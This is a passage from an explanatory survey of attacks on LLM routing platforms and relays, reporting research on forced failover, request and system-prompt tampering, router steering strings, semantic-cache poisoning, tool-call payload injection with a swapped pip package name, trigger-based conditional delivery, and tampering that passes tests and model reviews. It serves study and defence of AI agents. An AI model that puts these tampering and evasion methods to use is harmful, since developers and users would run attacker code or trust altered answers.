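An attacker who can't alter traffic on the preferred route may be able to push it onto a weaker one. The POODLE attack, which Google researchers published in 2014, is a well-known precedent from web security. In it, a network attacker breaks connection attempts until the browser retries with an obsolete encryption protocol that the attacker can exploit.

Attackers could use failover to redirect requests. An attacker on the network between a platform and a provider can block the connection even without being able to read it, and the platform may then send the request to another host. A user of a shared gateway might also trigger failover by using up its rate limit. In LiteLLM's sample configuration, a model deployment that fails more than three times in 30 seconds gets no traffic for the next 30 seconds, so a few well-timed errors could redirect everyone else's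 requests.

An attacker may be able to trigger a fallback without access to the network or the gateway. Coding agents read web pages and files, and an attacker could plant text there that is too long for the first model or that triggers its content filter. The platform would then move to the next model on the list. If that model is worse at resisting prompt injection, instructions in the same text are more likely to work. Similarly, an attacker could overload a filter that fails open and then send a request it would have blocked.

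LiteLLM callers could once force a fallback by adding a testing flag to a request, but the gateway has stripped these flags since version 1.85.0. In a release that accepted the flag and did not check permissions on fallbacks, a caller whose key allowed only a cheap model could have used the flag to reach an expensive one.

These attacks are inferences from how the software works, and the documentation does not describe anyone carrying them out. An easier method for a dishonest platform is to report a failure that never happened.

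Users can limit the damage by listing only models and hosts they would accept as a first choice. They can also turn failover off. In LiteLLM they can do this for a single request or a whole key, and in OpenRouter they can do it for a change of host. An attacker who causes a failure can then block a request but can't choose which model answers it. Similarly, signed responses offer little protection if the client also accepts unsigned ones.

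## How can a request be altered before the model sees it?

Routing platforms openly change requests to suit another model or to save money, and a hostile operator can use the same access to change what the model is asked. Some attackers can influence the platform's decisions without this access, by sending it text.

### Changes that platforms document

When a gateway converts a request to another format, some settings may have no equivalent. The gateway Bifrost removes the "verbosity", "store" and "service_tier" settings from requests it sends to OpenRouter.

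Gateways also differ in how they handle settings a model doesn't support. LiteLLM's *Drop Unsupported Params* gives the example of temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. LiteLLM returns an error by default but can drop the setting instead. By default, OpenRouter may use a host that ignores some settings. Losing a temperature setting may only make answers more varied, but losing one that forbids tool calls could matter much more.

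Platforms may also shorten prompts that are too long for the model. OpenRouter's *Message Transforms* describes a compression feature that removes or truncates messages from the middle of the prompt, on the grounds that models attend less to the middle. With compression on, OpenRouter may choose a model whose context limit is only half of what the request needs. For example, a request with a 9,000-token prompt and 1,000 tokens reserved for the answer could go to a model with a 5,000-token limit, which has room for only 4,000 tokens of the prompt. The feature is on by default for models with a limit of 8,192 tokens or less. If a client turns it off, a prompt that is too long produces an error.

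In LiteLLM, the gateway's operator can compress every request, even those that would already fit in the model's context window. LiteLLM's *Prompt Compression (Headroom)* recommends keeping compression optional when introducing it to only some users. LiteLLM's *Context Compression (Compresr)* describes another version, which sends tool outputs and retrieved documents to an outside company for shortening, so that company also reads part of the conversation. LiteLLM also has its own compression function, which always keeps the system messages and the latest user and assistant messages but may cut the rest.

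Some platforms may add their own instructions to a request. One relay that Wu and colleagues tested returned text in the style of a coding client and reported about 59,500 extra input tokens. This is consistent with a long added prompt, but the extra tokens could also come from altered accounting.

The altered request alone does not show whether a change was ordinary processing or manipulation, because deleting a paragraph to save space looks the same as deleting it to hide a warning. The distinction depends on whether the customer could know about the change and refuse it. OpenRouter's compression meets that standard because the company publishes the rule and lets clients turn it off. On a self-hosted gateway, the operator knows about the compression, but the staff who use the gateway may not.

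Some violations are easier to establish. Wu and colleagues point out that a client that has explicitly banned tool calls can check directly whether the response contains any.

### What a hostile operator can change

An operator, or an intruder with the same access, could add a sentence to a coding assistant's system prompt telling the model to prefer a particular software package. Removing text can do as much damage. For example, the operator could delete a developer's instruction not to change the production database, and the request would still look normal.

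Agents also send files, web pages and command output through the platform. When a developer asks for a security review, the operator could replace a vulnerable line of code with a safe one, and the model would correctly report that the code it received is safe. The operator could just as easily alter earlier turns, since each request repeats them, or insert a turn in which the user gives permission for something they never discussed. It could also reduce the amount of reasoning the model does, lower the limit on the answer's length or rewrite the description of a tool.

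After any of these changes, the model still writes the response, in its usual style. A provider's signature on the response would be valid, and would reveal the change only if the signature also covered the request.

Small changes to the instructions may have large effects. In an early pilot, Wu and colleagues removed an explicit instruction about refusals, and Claude Opus's score rose from 6 to 20 out of 40. They say this suggests that the model is sensitive to the prompt but does not prove that the instruction caused the difference.

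Zhao, Khazanchi and colleagues (2024) altered data supplied to two older models, GPT-3.5 and Gemini, in *Attacks on Third-Party APIs of Large Language Models*. Their attacker controlled an outside service the model used to look up facts, but a routing platform could make the same changes when the agent forwards the results. Replacing the people, organisations and places in news articles succeeded in 84% of cases with GPT-3.5 and 70% with Gemini. Inserting false names without removing the real ones succeeded in only 12% and 8%. Deleting the names succeeded in 92% and 81%, which is less surprising because the articles no longer contained them.

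### Why the model cannot tell who wrote its system prompt

Each message in a request has a role, such as "system" or "user". The provider's software turns the messages into one sequence of tokens, with markers that show where each role begins but not who wrote the message. Developers train models to give system instructions priority over the user's, so any instructions a platform writes into the system prompt get that priority too.

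The provider can't tell that an aggregator has added a system prompt either, because the request comes from the aggregator's own account and looks like an ordinary request from a customer entitled to write system prompts.

A suspicious user could ask the model to repeat its instructions, but the answer comes back through the platform, which can edit it. The model may refuse a plainly harmful instruction but is much less likely to refuse one a legitimate developer might give, such as to recommend one company's products.

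### Experiments on factual recall

Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Falsehoods*, measured how easily an intermediary can make a model give wrong answers to questions it can normally answer. They gave seven models 1,000 questions from each of three public collections, without any documents to consult. For each model, they kept only the questions it had answered correctly, added text to those questions in three ways, and ran each one ten times.

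The table shows the share of wrong answers, averaged over the three collections. The figures for individual models follow from the accuracies Fastowski and colleagues report.

| Added text | All seven models | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction to give a wrong answer | 55.3% | 41.8% | 85.3% | 50.3% |
| A false statement about the subject | 42.9% | 17.2% | 30.3% | 69.6% |
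| A statement about something unrelated | 26.3% | 17.4% | 17.7% | 30.3% |

The crudest attack worked best on average. Fastowski and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini did so badly because its training made it good at following instructions. If so, more capable models will not necessarily resist better. A model that gives a wrong answer on request still has the correct fact, but is following an instruction that appears to come from the user.

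False statements are a better test of whether an intermediary can mislead a model, and the models differed widely in how they responded to them. Phi-3.5-mini, a small model, gave wrong answers most of the time. GPT-4o did no worse with a false statement about the subject than with an irrelevant one. Some of its errors may not come from the attack, because the experiment selected questions using each model's most probable answer but ran the attacks with normal randomness. All seven models are old by late-2026 standards.

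Fastowski and colleagues also trained classifiers to detect the attacks from how uncertain the model was about each token of its answer. They measured the chance that a classifier would rate an attacked answer as more suspicious than an unattacked one, where guessing would score 50%. Classifiers trained for a single attack reached 87–95% on average, but one meant to catch all three reached only 59%. Since the unattacked examples were all correct answers, the classifiers may partly have learned to recognise mistakes.

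This defence also assumes an attacker who can change the question but not the response, such as a malicious browser extension. A routing platform handles both, so it could change the token probabilities that the client needs for the check.

### Steering a router that picks the model

Someone who can only send text to a platform may still be able to affect which model answers. In model routing, a small program estimates how difficult each request is. If *S*(*x*) is the score for request *x* and *τ* is a threshold that the operator sets, the simplest version is

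model = strong if *S*(*x*) ≥ *τ*, otherwise weak.

The strong model is the more expensive one. In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) looked for a short string *c* that raises the router's score for almost any request when placed in front of it. Telling the router to treat the request as complex did not work well. Instead, they started with a meaningless string, repeatedly tried random replacements for one token, and kept the version that scored highest. The search took at most about half an hour on one graphics processor, and the resulting string looked like gibberish.

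They tested the gibberish strings on four open-source routers with open-ended questions, multiple-choice questions and school mathematics. When the attacker knew the router, 73–100% of the requests meant for the weak model went to the strong one. Strings developed on one router also worked on others, though less reliably, with success ranging from 16% to 82% on the multiple-choice questions. The answers did not generally get worse, because the models mostly ignored the strings.

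Shafran and colleagues then tried the same strings on commercial services in late 2024, using 72 questions:

- On Unify, 79–91% of the requests meant for the weak model moved to the strong one, and the total cost rose by a factor of about 1.7.
- On NotDiamond, only 15–21% moved. That service already sent 82% of the original requests to the strong model.
- OpenRouter's automatic router then chose among three models and sent 96% of the questions to the cheapest. Nine of the 40 strings moved all of them to GPT-4o, which raised the cost from $0.03 to $0.25. The other strings had no effect.

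The victim is usually the business that pays for the model. A user who pays a flat price per question could use the trick to get the expensive model every time, or a competitor could use it to run up the business's bill. A dishonest platform doesn't need the trick, since it can choose the model itself.

Attackers can also push requests towards the weaker model, though less reliably. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the same four routers, with GPT-4o as the strong model and the older Mixtral 8x7B as the weak one. Its 250 harmful prompts succeeded 10.4% of the time on GPT-4o and 76% on Mixtral. Against the most vulnerable router, an attacker who could see the router's scores moved 92% of the prompts meant for GPT-4o to Mixtral, and the overall share of harmful answers rose from 43% to 73%. Against another router, the same method moved only 9%, and harmful answers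 did not increase.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues also cite a report that putting "Respond quickly" before a harmful question made the router in OpenAI's GPT-5 send it to a faster, less secure model, which answered it. Plain instructions failed in Shafran and colleagues' tests, so whether they work may depend on the router and on whether the aim is to reach a weaker or a stronger model.

#### Defences for routers

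A defence has to be cheap, because routing exists to save money. One option is to filter requests by perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is, according to a language model. For one router, Shafran and colleagues found that a filter could catch 97% of altered requests while wrongly flagging 3% of normal ones. But when they searched for strings with ordinary perplexity to use in the altered requests, the filter caught none in their example. These strings still worked, although their success rate fell substantially on some tests, in one case from 100% to 66%.

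An operator could also ask a language model to judge or rephrase each request, but that adds another model call. Watching for users who reach the expensive model unusually often costs less, but attackers can evade this by opening new accounts, and it can flag users who just ask hard questions.

RerouteGuard is a detector trained on pairs of normal and altered requests. It compares each new request with several normal ones and blocks it if most of the comparisons look suspicious. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that it detected all the existing attacks they tried and, on average, wrongly blocked fewer than 2.5% of normal requests, or one in 40. The perplexity filter also did well until attackers designed strings to evade it, so results on existing attacks are weak evidence of how well a defense will handle new ones.

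A client that names a specific model avoids the problem, because the router has no choice to make.

### Planting answers in a semantic cache

A platform with a semantic cache may answer a request without sending it to a model. The cache stores earlier questions and answers and reuses an answer when a new question is similar enough. In prompt caching, the model still writes a new answer, but the provider reuses its internal calculations when a prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one.

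To compare questions, the cache uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If *f*(*q*) is the list for question *q*, the cache reuses the answer to an old question *q*′ when

similarity(*f*(*q*), *f*(*q*′)) ≥ *τ*.

An attacker can write a question that the embedding model places close to a victim's question but that makes the language model give an answer the attacker has chosen. The cache stores that answer and, when the victim asks their question, finds a match and returns it. The attacker doesn't have to break into the cache, but the two must share it.

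*From Similarity to Vulnerability* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this weakness is part of the design, because a semantic cache saves nothing unless similar inputs match. Cryptographers, by contrast, want a small change in the input to produce a completely different output, so that nobody can find two inputs that match.

Loose matching causes errors even without an attacker. For any stored answer,

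P(wrong | match) ≥ 1 − P(right) / P(match).

If a cached answer is right for 20% of incoming questions but the cache returns it for 25%, at least 5 of every 25 matches, or 20%, are wrong.

In the main experiment, Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried to plant malicious answers to 50 ordinary questions in GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache. They added a string of optimised tokens to each malicious prompt until it matched the target question. The planted entry matched in 87% of cases when they tested candidates directly on the target system, and in 83% when they did most of the testing on a substitute embedding model. The returned answers showed the malicious behaviour in 81% and 77% of cases, respectively. Match rates on caching services from Amazon and Microsoft were 78–88%.

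The same method works when the cache stores tool calls. In a test with agents, the share of correct tool choices fell from 93% to 9%. In a demonstration with a financial agent, the attacker planted an answer containing an order to sell 5,000 shares. When a victim then asked about market news, the agent placed the order from the victim's account.

#### Defences for caches

Giving each user a separate cache stops one user from planting answers for another, but it removes much of the saving because users can't reuse answers to each other's questions. Zhang, Liu and colleagues also tried adding a secret random string to every question before calculating its embedding. This lowered the match rate by at most 21 percentage points, so most attacks still worked.

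*LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks the answer as well as the question. When the cache finds a match, a small model writes the first 20 tokens of a new answer, and the cache returns the stored answer only if its opening is similar to the new one. An attacker fully controls the planted question but has much less control over how the answer begins, because a harmful answer usually differs from a genuine one from the start.

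They compared this with older defences against four attacks. The table counts only attempts in which the model had produced the answer the attacker wanted.

| Defence | What it checks | Attacks that still matched | Legitimate matches kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Similarity of the questions only | 80–97% | 100% |
| Perplexity filter | Whether the question looks natural | 65–97% | 95% |
| Question-and-answer filter | Whether the answer fits the question | 41–72% | 95% |
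| Language model as judge | Whether the question looks like an attack | 1–87% | 99% |
| LaCache | Whether a new answer begins the same way | 0–14% | 93% |

The extra check takes about 50–70 milliseconds. Liang and colleagues estimate that the cache keeps 73–97% of the computing savings it would have had without the check. When attackers knew about LaCache and tried to match both the question and the start of the answer, they succeeded in 4 of 200 attempts with one method and none of 200 with another.

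Liang and colleagues had more success with planted questions that asked for the normal answer first and put the malicious content after it, beyond the 20 tokens that LaCache checks. The model complied in 33.5% of attempts, and 50.7% of those passed the check, for an overall success rate of 17%. In most successful cases, the genuine answer came first and often contradicted what followed, so a careful reader might notice the attack, but an agent that runs a tool call at the end of the answer might not.

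## How can a response be altered before anyone acts on it?

A platform can write a harmful result directly into the response, rather than altering the request and relying on the model to produce it. The client then acts on whatever response it receives.

### Payload injection

In what Liu and colleagues call payload injection, the platform rewrites a tool call after the provider sends it and before the client receives it. It keeps the tool's name and argument structure and changes only the content. *The Cost of Proxies* (2026) gives an example in which the model tells an agent to download an installer from a program's official website and run it. The platform replaces the website's address with the attacker's, so the agent runs the attacker's installer.

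With a coding agent, that one change lets the attacker run any code on the developer's machine. Xie and colleagues point out that the damage depends on what the agent's tools can reach, so it may be smaller with other agents. For example, an attacker can do little through an agent that can only look up train times.

A rule that allows downloads only from approved websites would stop the installer swap. Liu and colleagues describe a second form, dependency-targeted injection, that gets around such a rule. Programmers often install packages, which are ready-made pieces of code, by name from a public registry such as PyPI, the main one for Python. The attacker first publishes a malicious package there under a name that resembles a legitimate one. The platform then substitutes that name for the legitimate one in the agent's install command.

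Here is the relevant part of a tool call with invented package names, as the provider sends it:

```json
{"name": "run_command",
 "arguments": "{\"command\": \"pip install demo-charts\"}"}
```

And as the client receives it:

```json
{"name": "run_command",
 "arguments": "{\"command\": \"pip install demo-chrats\"}"}
```

Two letters are swapped, but the call is still valid, and both versions install from the same trusted registry. Checking the package name against an approved list would catch the swap, and a person reading the command closely might notice it too.

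The package stays on the machine after the session ends. *The Cost of Proxies* notes that a user who stops using the platform therefore still has the attacker's code.

### Conditional delivery

A platform that rewrote every install command would soon attract complaints. With conditional delivery, it behaves honestly until a request meets some condition. Crosley, working from the full text of Liu and colleagues' paper, lists five kinds of trigger:

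- the name of the tool
- particular words in the content
- signs of who the user is or how they work, such as auto-approval mode
- the time
- the number of requests so far

The platform can look for all of these in traffic it already reads. The files an agent has opened usually reveal the project's programming language, and the agent's instructions may reveal how much freedom it has.

Triggers make short tests nearly useless. When tampering is random, more testing always helps. If a platform tampers at random with 1% of tool calls, a customer who sends 100 test requests has a 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 37%, chance of seeing nothing wrong, and needs about 300 requests to bring that below 5%. But if the platform waits until an account has made 50 requests, a test of ten will find nothing, however often the customer repeats it with a new account. If it tampers only with Rust projects, even a million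 test requests in Python won't reveal the risk to Rust programmers. Liu and colleagues found both kinds of trigger on the market.

Conditional delivery also lets an attacker target sessions in auto-approval mode. Nobody confirms commands in these sessions, so an altered command is less likely to be noticed.

### Delivery to four agent programs

Liu and colleagues built a research proxy called Mine, which carries out the attacks, to test whether agent programs would accept altered tool calls. They connected it to OpenClaw, OpenCode, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. According to Crosley, they sent 1,000 requests through each program for each type of attack. The altered call was valid on arrival in 100% of cases for ordinary payload injection and 99.6% for the dependency-targeted version.

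These high figures are not surprising, because the proxy writes its calls in the format each program expects and none of the four programs checks where a call came from. The test does show that differences between the programs' formats are not an obstacle for an attacker.

Liu and colleagues call the figures compatibility measurements because a program can receive a call without running the command in it. The program may ask the user for permission or apply a rule that forbids the command. It may also run the command in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the command can reach. Mine's percentages were measured before any of these steps, so they don't show how many attacks would have succeeded.

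### Four levels of injection

Fu and colleagues also examined what the agent does with the altered response. They define four levels of injection, L1 to L4, which differ mainly in how coherent the altered response is. In the notation used earlier, where a response consists of text *x* and an executed part *c*, let *a* be the attacker's tool call.

| Level | What the client receives | How it looks to a reader | Average time per turn |
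|---|---|---|---|
| L1: substitution | Only *a*, with no text | A command without explanation | 15–19 s |
| L2: appending | *x*, *c* and then *a* | A normal answer with one extra command | 22–30 s |
| L3: polishing | *c* with *a* inserted, and a new text that fits both | A normal answer that explains the extra command | 38–50 s |
| L4: distribution alignment | A whole new response that contains *a* | A normal answer with no visible join | 33–42 s |

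The times show the range across the four agents in the study. They include the agents' own work, so they don't isolate the delay the alteration adds.

Suppose a model responds "I'll run the tests" and calls the test command. At L1, the developer sees only an unexplained command. At L2, the tests run, and then the attacker's command runs. At L3, a language model has rewritten the sentence to "I'll install a missing package and run the tests", which gives the developer an explanation for the attacker's command.

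An extra tool call is not always an attack. Wu and colleagues found four relays that returned tool calls even though the request had disabled them, but no evidence that the calls were malicious.

At L4 the platform doesn't edit the response but generates a new one, running the same model twice in parallel. One run sees only the genuine conversation. The other also sees the provider's real answer, the attacker's tool call and an instruction to include it. At each step the platform mixes the two sets of probabilities for the next token:

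P(token) = α × P<sub>attack</sub>(token) + (1 − α) × P<sub>clean</sub>(token).

Fu and colleagues set α to 0.75. If the attack run gives a word a 90% chance and the clean run gives it 2%, its chance in the mixture is 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.02, or 68%. Both runs then continue from the word the platform picks. The attack run makes the response more likely to follow the attacker's command, while the clean run keeps the wording close to what the model would normally write.

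This method needs the model's probabilities at every step. A platform can get them from an open-weight model it runs itself, but APIs for closed models do not usually provide them in full. L4 is therefore less practical than the other levels for many of the most widely used models.

### Whether agents run the altered call

Agents behave differently from one run to the next, which makes it hard to tell what an injection caused. Fu and colleagues built a test system called SIDEL to deal with this. It records an ordinary run, including every response from the provider, then replays the responses to the agent, altering one at a randomly chosen turn.

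They wrote 400 malicious tool calls by hand, 100 in each of four categories: running malicious code, introducing bugs, stealing private data, and supply-chain attacks such as installing a harmful package. Of these, 277 run a shell command, 74 create a file, and 49 edit one. They tried each call on three tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects, for a total of 1,200 injections per combination of agent and settings.

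Their main measure is the defence success rate:

DSR = malicious calls denied before execution / all malicious calls.

Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode were tested at all four levels, in modes that skip permission requests. The agents denied none of the 19,200 injected calls, so the defence success rate was 0% in all 16 combinations of agent and level.

In one run, the agent's task was to fix a false warning in SQLFluff, a program that checks database code. The agent made a plan, read the rule that produced the warning and looked at the rule's tests. On the fourth turn, it received the injected call, a command unrelated to the bug that would download and run a script from the internet. The agent ran the command without triggering a review.

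#### Permission modes

A mode that skips permission requests is designed to let tool calls through, so a 0% result in that mode is almost certain. The stricter modes are a better test of whether an agent's own safeguards work.

| Agent | Most permissive mode | Stricter modes tested |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | bypassPermissions | plan, acceptEdits, auto |
| Codex | Full Access | Auto |
| Cursor | Run Everything | Auto-review |
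| OpenCode | Build, with everything allowed | Plan |

The rate was 0% in these too. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent is supposed to read files and propose changes without making any. Fu and colleagues explain that this restriction is an instruction to the model in the prompt. An injected tool call never goes through the model, so the program executes it despite the restriction.

In some of the other modes, a language model reviews risky calls before they run. But the agent sends the review request through the same routing platform, so a platform that has injected a command can also write the review that approves it.

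Fu and colleagues wanted to study automated behaviour, so they left out Claude Code's default mode, which repeatedly asks a person for approval. They also left out a mode that runs only actions approved in advance. Their results therefore do not measure how often an attentive developer would stop an injected command. A developer would probably find it easier to reject an unexplained L1 command than an L3 command that comes with a plausible reason.

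#### Models

Another test used only L1 and kept Claude Code in its most permissive mode while varying the model behind it. The rate was 0% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Kimi-2.7 Code and Qwen3.6-Plus, though the choice of model could hardly have affected this result.

The share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell by 0.91 percentage points with each of the DeepSeek models and by about 7.3 points with the other two. Runs took 0.3 to 2.1 more turns on average. A developer who judged the agent by whether it fixed the bug might notice nothing unusual. The differences between models are not reliable, though, because there were only three tasks.

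#### What a rate of zero means

The 0% result is strong evidence that, in the modes tested, these agents had no built-in check that stopped an injected call. If the 1,200 trials were independent, this result would put the true rate below about 3/1,200, or 0.25%, with 95% confidence. But the trials are not independent because they repeat the same 400 calls on the same three tasks, so an unusual project or command could still trigger a safeguard.

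Defence success counts only the calls that the agent denied, so a score of zero can include attacks whose commands ran and then failed. The replay also takes the responses on all other turns from the recording, so the model cannot notice an odd command in the conversation and object to it. On a real platform it could, unless the platform also removed the command from later requests.

The figure also does not apply to agents with extra protection. Fu and colleagues added separate filters and reviewers, which stopped some of the injected calls but never all of them.

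### Faults that pass the tests

A developer who lets an agent run commands unsupervised may still check its work afterwards by running tests and reading the changes. Luo and colleagues designed their Relay Tampering Attack to survive this check. It has four steps:

1. The platform forwards the request and receives the model's genuine response.
2. It changes one field in the part that the agent executes, such as a line in a code edit.
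3. It sends the changed field back to the same model, using the user's key, and has the model write the rest of the response around it.
4. It delivers the result and stops interfering once it has achieved its goal.

The third step is optional. It resembles Fu and colleagues' L3, but the text comes from the model the user chose, so its style matches the rest of the conversation.

Luo and colleagues tried the attack on Claude Code with a real bug in Django, a framework for building websites. The correct code passed text through a function that escapes it, so any code a visitor types appears on the page as harmless text. The platform replaced this function with one that marks the text as safe. This created a cross-site scripting vulnerability, which lets an attacker run code in other visitors' browsers. The project's tests still passed, and the agent reported a verified fix. The same happened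 with all five models they tried: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.1 and MiniMax-M2.5.

They call this false-green verification, after the green mark that developers' tools show when tests pass. The tests were written to check for the bug, so they don't catch faults that nobody thought to look for.

#### What the percentages count

Luo and colleagues report three headline figures, and each has a different denominator.

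| Test material | Result | Share of what | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Django bugs from SWE-bench | 69.0% failed a hidden security check | Runs in which the platform forced a vulnerable edit | 10.5% without the attack |
| APPS, a set of programming exercises | 99.7% contained the weakened behaviour | Solutions that passed the public tests | 0% without the attack |
| Agent Security Bench (ASB), simulated jobs for agents | 89.1% ended with the agent redirected | Attacked tasks | 42.6% for direct prompt injection |

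The Django figure comes from a small experiment. Of 18 bugs, 12 allowed a reliable malicious edit, and running five models on each of those 12 gave 60 runs. The 95% confidence interval is 57.6–77.4%.

The 69.0% counts every run that hid a fault, whether or not the patch passed the public tests. In the same runs, 51.7% of the patches passed those tests, compared with roughly 60% without the attack. From the 69.0% and 51.7% alone, the share of runs that both passed and hid a fault could be anywhere from 21% to 52%. For types of vulnerability where the model could complete the task, the attack defeated the security check in 80–100% of runs. For two types where the model never passed, the attack never succeeded.

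The APPS experiment was larger, with 100 exercises for each of the five models. Under attack, 62.4% of the 500 attempts passed the public tests, compared with 65.4% without the attack. Of the 312 solutions that passed under attack, 311 contained the weakened behaviour. Across all 500 attempts, including those that failed the tests, 72.6% contained it.

The platform put the weakness into the code itself, and tests for programming exercises mainly check for the right output, so the 99.7% success rate is less impressive than it looks. It shows how little such tests reveal about security, which is a problem for anyone who approves an agent's work because it passes them.

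#### What a developer could still notice

According to Luo and colleagues, none of the signals that developers usually check distinguished an altered run from an unaltered one. They include the record of changed lines among these signals, which slightly overstates the case because the malicious line is visible there. It looks like ordinary code, and a hurried reviewer would probably accept it, but someone who knew what the Django function did could object. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a program that inspects each edit can catch some malicious ones.

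Step three also leaves traces, because having the model rewrite the response takes an extra call and roughly doubles the tokens for that turn. If the platform makes the call through the user's own provider account, it appears on the provider's bill, which the platform can't edit. If the platform uses its own account, the user sees only the token count the platform chooses to report.

A statistical comparison with normal output from the same model flagged 54% of the altered responses, compared with 90% when the platform had altered the request instead. Altered responses are harder to flag because the model wrote most of the text.

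Luo and colleagues ran all these attacks on their own relay, using the New API software and their own keys. Each figure comes from a single run.

### How this differs from prompt injection

Unlike prompt injection, payload injection does not require the model to follow a harmful instruction. In prompt injection, that instruction may be in the user's request (direct injection) or in something the agent reads, such as a web page or a tool's output (indirect injection).

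Luo and colleagues used ASB, which covers agents in ten professional roles, to compare these attacks. The table shows how often each attack redirected the agent.

| Model | Direct prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection | Platform alters the response | Platform alters the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 38.1% | 45.0% | 95.6% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.6% | 46.2% | 61.9% | 100.0% |
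| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.6% | 26.2% | 94.4% | 96.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 60.0% | 15.0% | 99.4% | 98.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 38.8% | 8.1% | 94.4% | 100.0% |
| Average | 42.6% | 28.1% | 89.1% | 98.9% |

Luo and colleagues warn that prompt injection and response tampering are not directly comparable. Someone who plants text on a web page has much less power than someone who runs the platform, but far more people can do it, so the higher figure for tampering doesn't make it the greater danger overall. The difference does support the earlier point that alignment training offers little protection against the platform.

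Claude Opus 4.6 is the exception in the response column, at 61.9%. If the model played no part after the alteration, all five figures should be about the same. They may differ because an agent calls the model again on every turn, which gives a cautious model more chances to stop.

The last column complicates the case for treating the response as more vulnerable than the request. Altering the request worked even better than altering the response on ASB, but less well on the coding tests. When the platform altered the request, 55.6% of the Django runs and none of the APPS solutions failed the security check. A platform could choose whichever method suits the task.

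An attacker who wants to stay hidden also needs the user's own task to succeed, because a user who gets what they asked for has less reason to investigate. Luo and colleagues measured this on AgentDojo, a set of 949 test cases covering banking, office work, Slack messages and travel. Under response tampering, the agent carried out the attacker's action in 72.5% of cases and still completed 50.3% of the users' tasks. Under prompt injection, it completed only 11.4% of the users' tasks.

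Prompt injection and payload injection also leave different evidence. After a successful prompt injection, the provider's logs contain the harmful tool call because the model wrote it. After payload injection, the provider's logs contain the original call and the client's logs contain the altered one. Each log looks normal on its own, so an investigator would have to compare the two, but a customer of a reseller relay has no access to the provider's logs.

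### Altered answers for human readers

A platform can change the text of an answer as easily as a tool call. It could replace a link, a digit in an account number or the dose of a medicine. Permission prompts and sandboxes don't help, because it is the reader who acts on the answer. Wu and colleagues note that a relay can change an answer even when it uses the requested model, so checking which model answered would not reveal the change.

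Software sometimes acts on plain text as well. If a company's program asks a model to reply "approve" or "reject" to each expense claim, a platform can reverse the decision by changing one word. The signature scheme that Luo and colleagues propose covers tool calls but not free text, so it would not detect this change.

In *Attacking LLMs and AI Agents* (2025), Guo, Tang and Huang describe platforms that add advertisements, propaganda or false facts to answers. They first came across the practice in underground markets, where sellers distributed modified models that promoted gambling sites. They say a dishonest platform can edit both the request and the result.

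One demonstration edited only the request. It placed an attack prompt and a list of prepared answers before the user's question and sent everything to Google's Gemini 2.5. Gemini then answered that the capital of Australia was Tokyo and recommended a gambling site as an investment.

Fastowski and colleagues give the example of a browser extension that adds false claims about candidates to voters' questions. The voter can't tell from the answer whether the attacker altered the question or the answer, or whether the model made a mistake.

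The provider may get the blame for a response that the platform altered. Guo and colleagues give the example of a platform that inserts racist remarks into ChatGPT's answer. If the user posts a screenshot, most people will assume that OpenAI's model wrote the remarks.

Some free services already include advertisements in their responses. In *AI Magic in Node-RED (free)*, a forum post about a visual programming tool, a developer describes using a free API from Pollinations that offers many models and includes advertisements in some of its results. The developer's code removes them by deleting everything after the first three dashes in a row, which works only if the advertisement comes at the end of the response, after those dashes.

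An advertisement written into the answer has no such marker. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that puts personalised product advertisements in its answers. They divided 179 participants into groups that saw no advertisements, labelled ones or unlabelled ones. Participants had difficulty detecting the advertisements, and they rated the answers with unlabelled ones more highly. Once they learned about the advertisements, they found them manipulative and intrusive.

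In that experiment the chatbot's own developers added the advertisements, so it does not show how often routing platforms add them. But each participant saw only one version of the chatbot and could not compare its answers with ad-free ones. A routing platform's customers likewise have no unaltered response to compare with the one they receive.

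## Does the platform deliver the model that was ordered?

Even if a platform alters neither the request nor the answer, it can cheat the customer by secretly sending the request to a different model from the one ordered. This is called model substitution. An undisclosed failover has the same effect, even if the operator gains nothing from it.

### The incentive, and the returned model name

Models differ greatly in price. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens on OpenRouter, while GLM-4.7, a mid-priced model, cost $0.38 and $2 (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026, *KBF*).

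Suppose a relay's customer uses a million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens. At those prices, Opus costs the relay 5 + 0.2 × 25 = $10, and GLM-4.7 costs 0.38 + 0.2 × 2 = $0.78. If the relay sells Opus at half price, it receives $5. It loses $5 if it supplies Opus and earns $4.22 if it substitutes GLM-4.7. It breaks even if it sends about 54% of the requests to GLM-4.7.

A low price does not prove substitution, because a relay may have a cheaper source of the real model. Wu and colleagues mention promotions and different account arrangements as possible reasons.

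The model name in the response doesn't prove which model answered, because the relay can write anything there. In Wu and colleagues' tests of 20 relays, the returned names mostly matched the request, even though several relays gave much worse answers than the official model. Asking the model what it is doesn't help much either. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) avoided such questions because a system prompt can specify which name the model gives. So a customer has to judge the model by how it answers.

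### How identity tests work

Most tests compare the relay's answers with answers from the model's official API. They differ in what they ask and what they compare.

#### Knowledge-boundary questions

Most models know common facts, and any one model answers very obscure questions inconsistently. Between these extremes are questions that one model answers the same way every time but others often answer differently. The answer can even be wrong, as long as the model keeps repeating it. Fang and colleagues built a test called KBF (Knowledge-Boundary Fingerprinting) on such questions:

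1. The tester has the official model propose little-known numerical facts, asks about each one again under different settings, and keeps the questions with stable answers.
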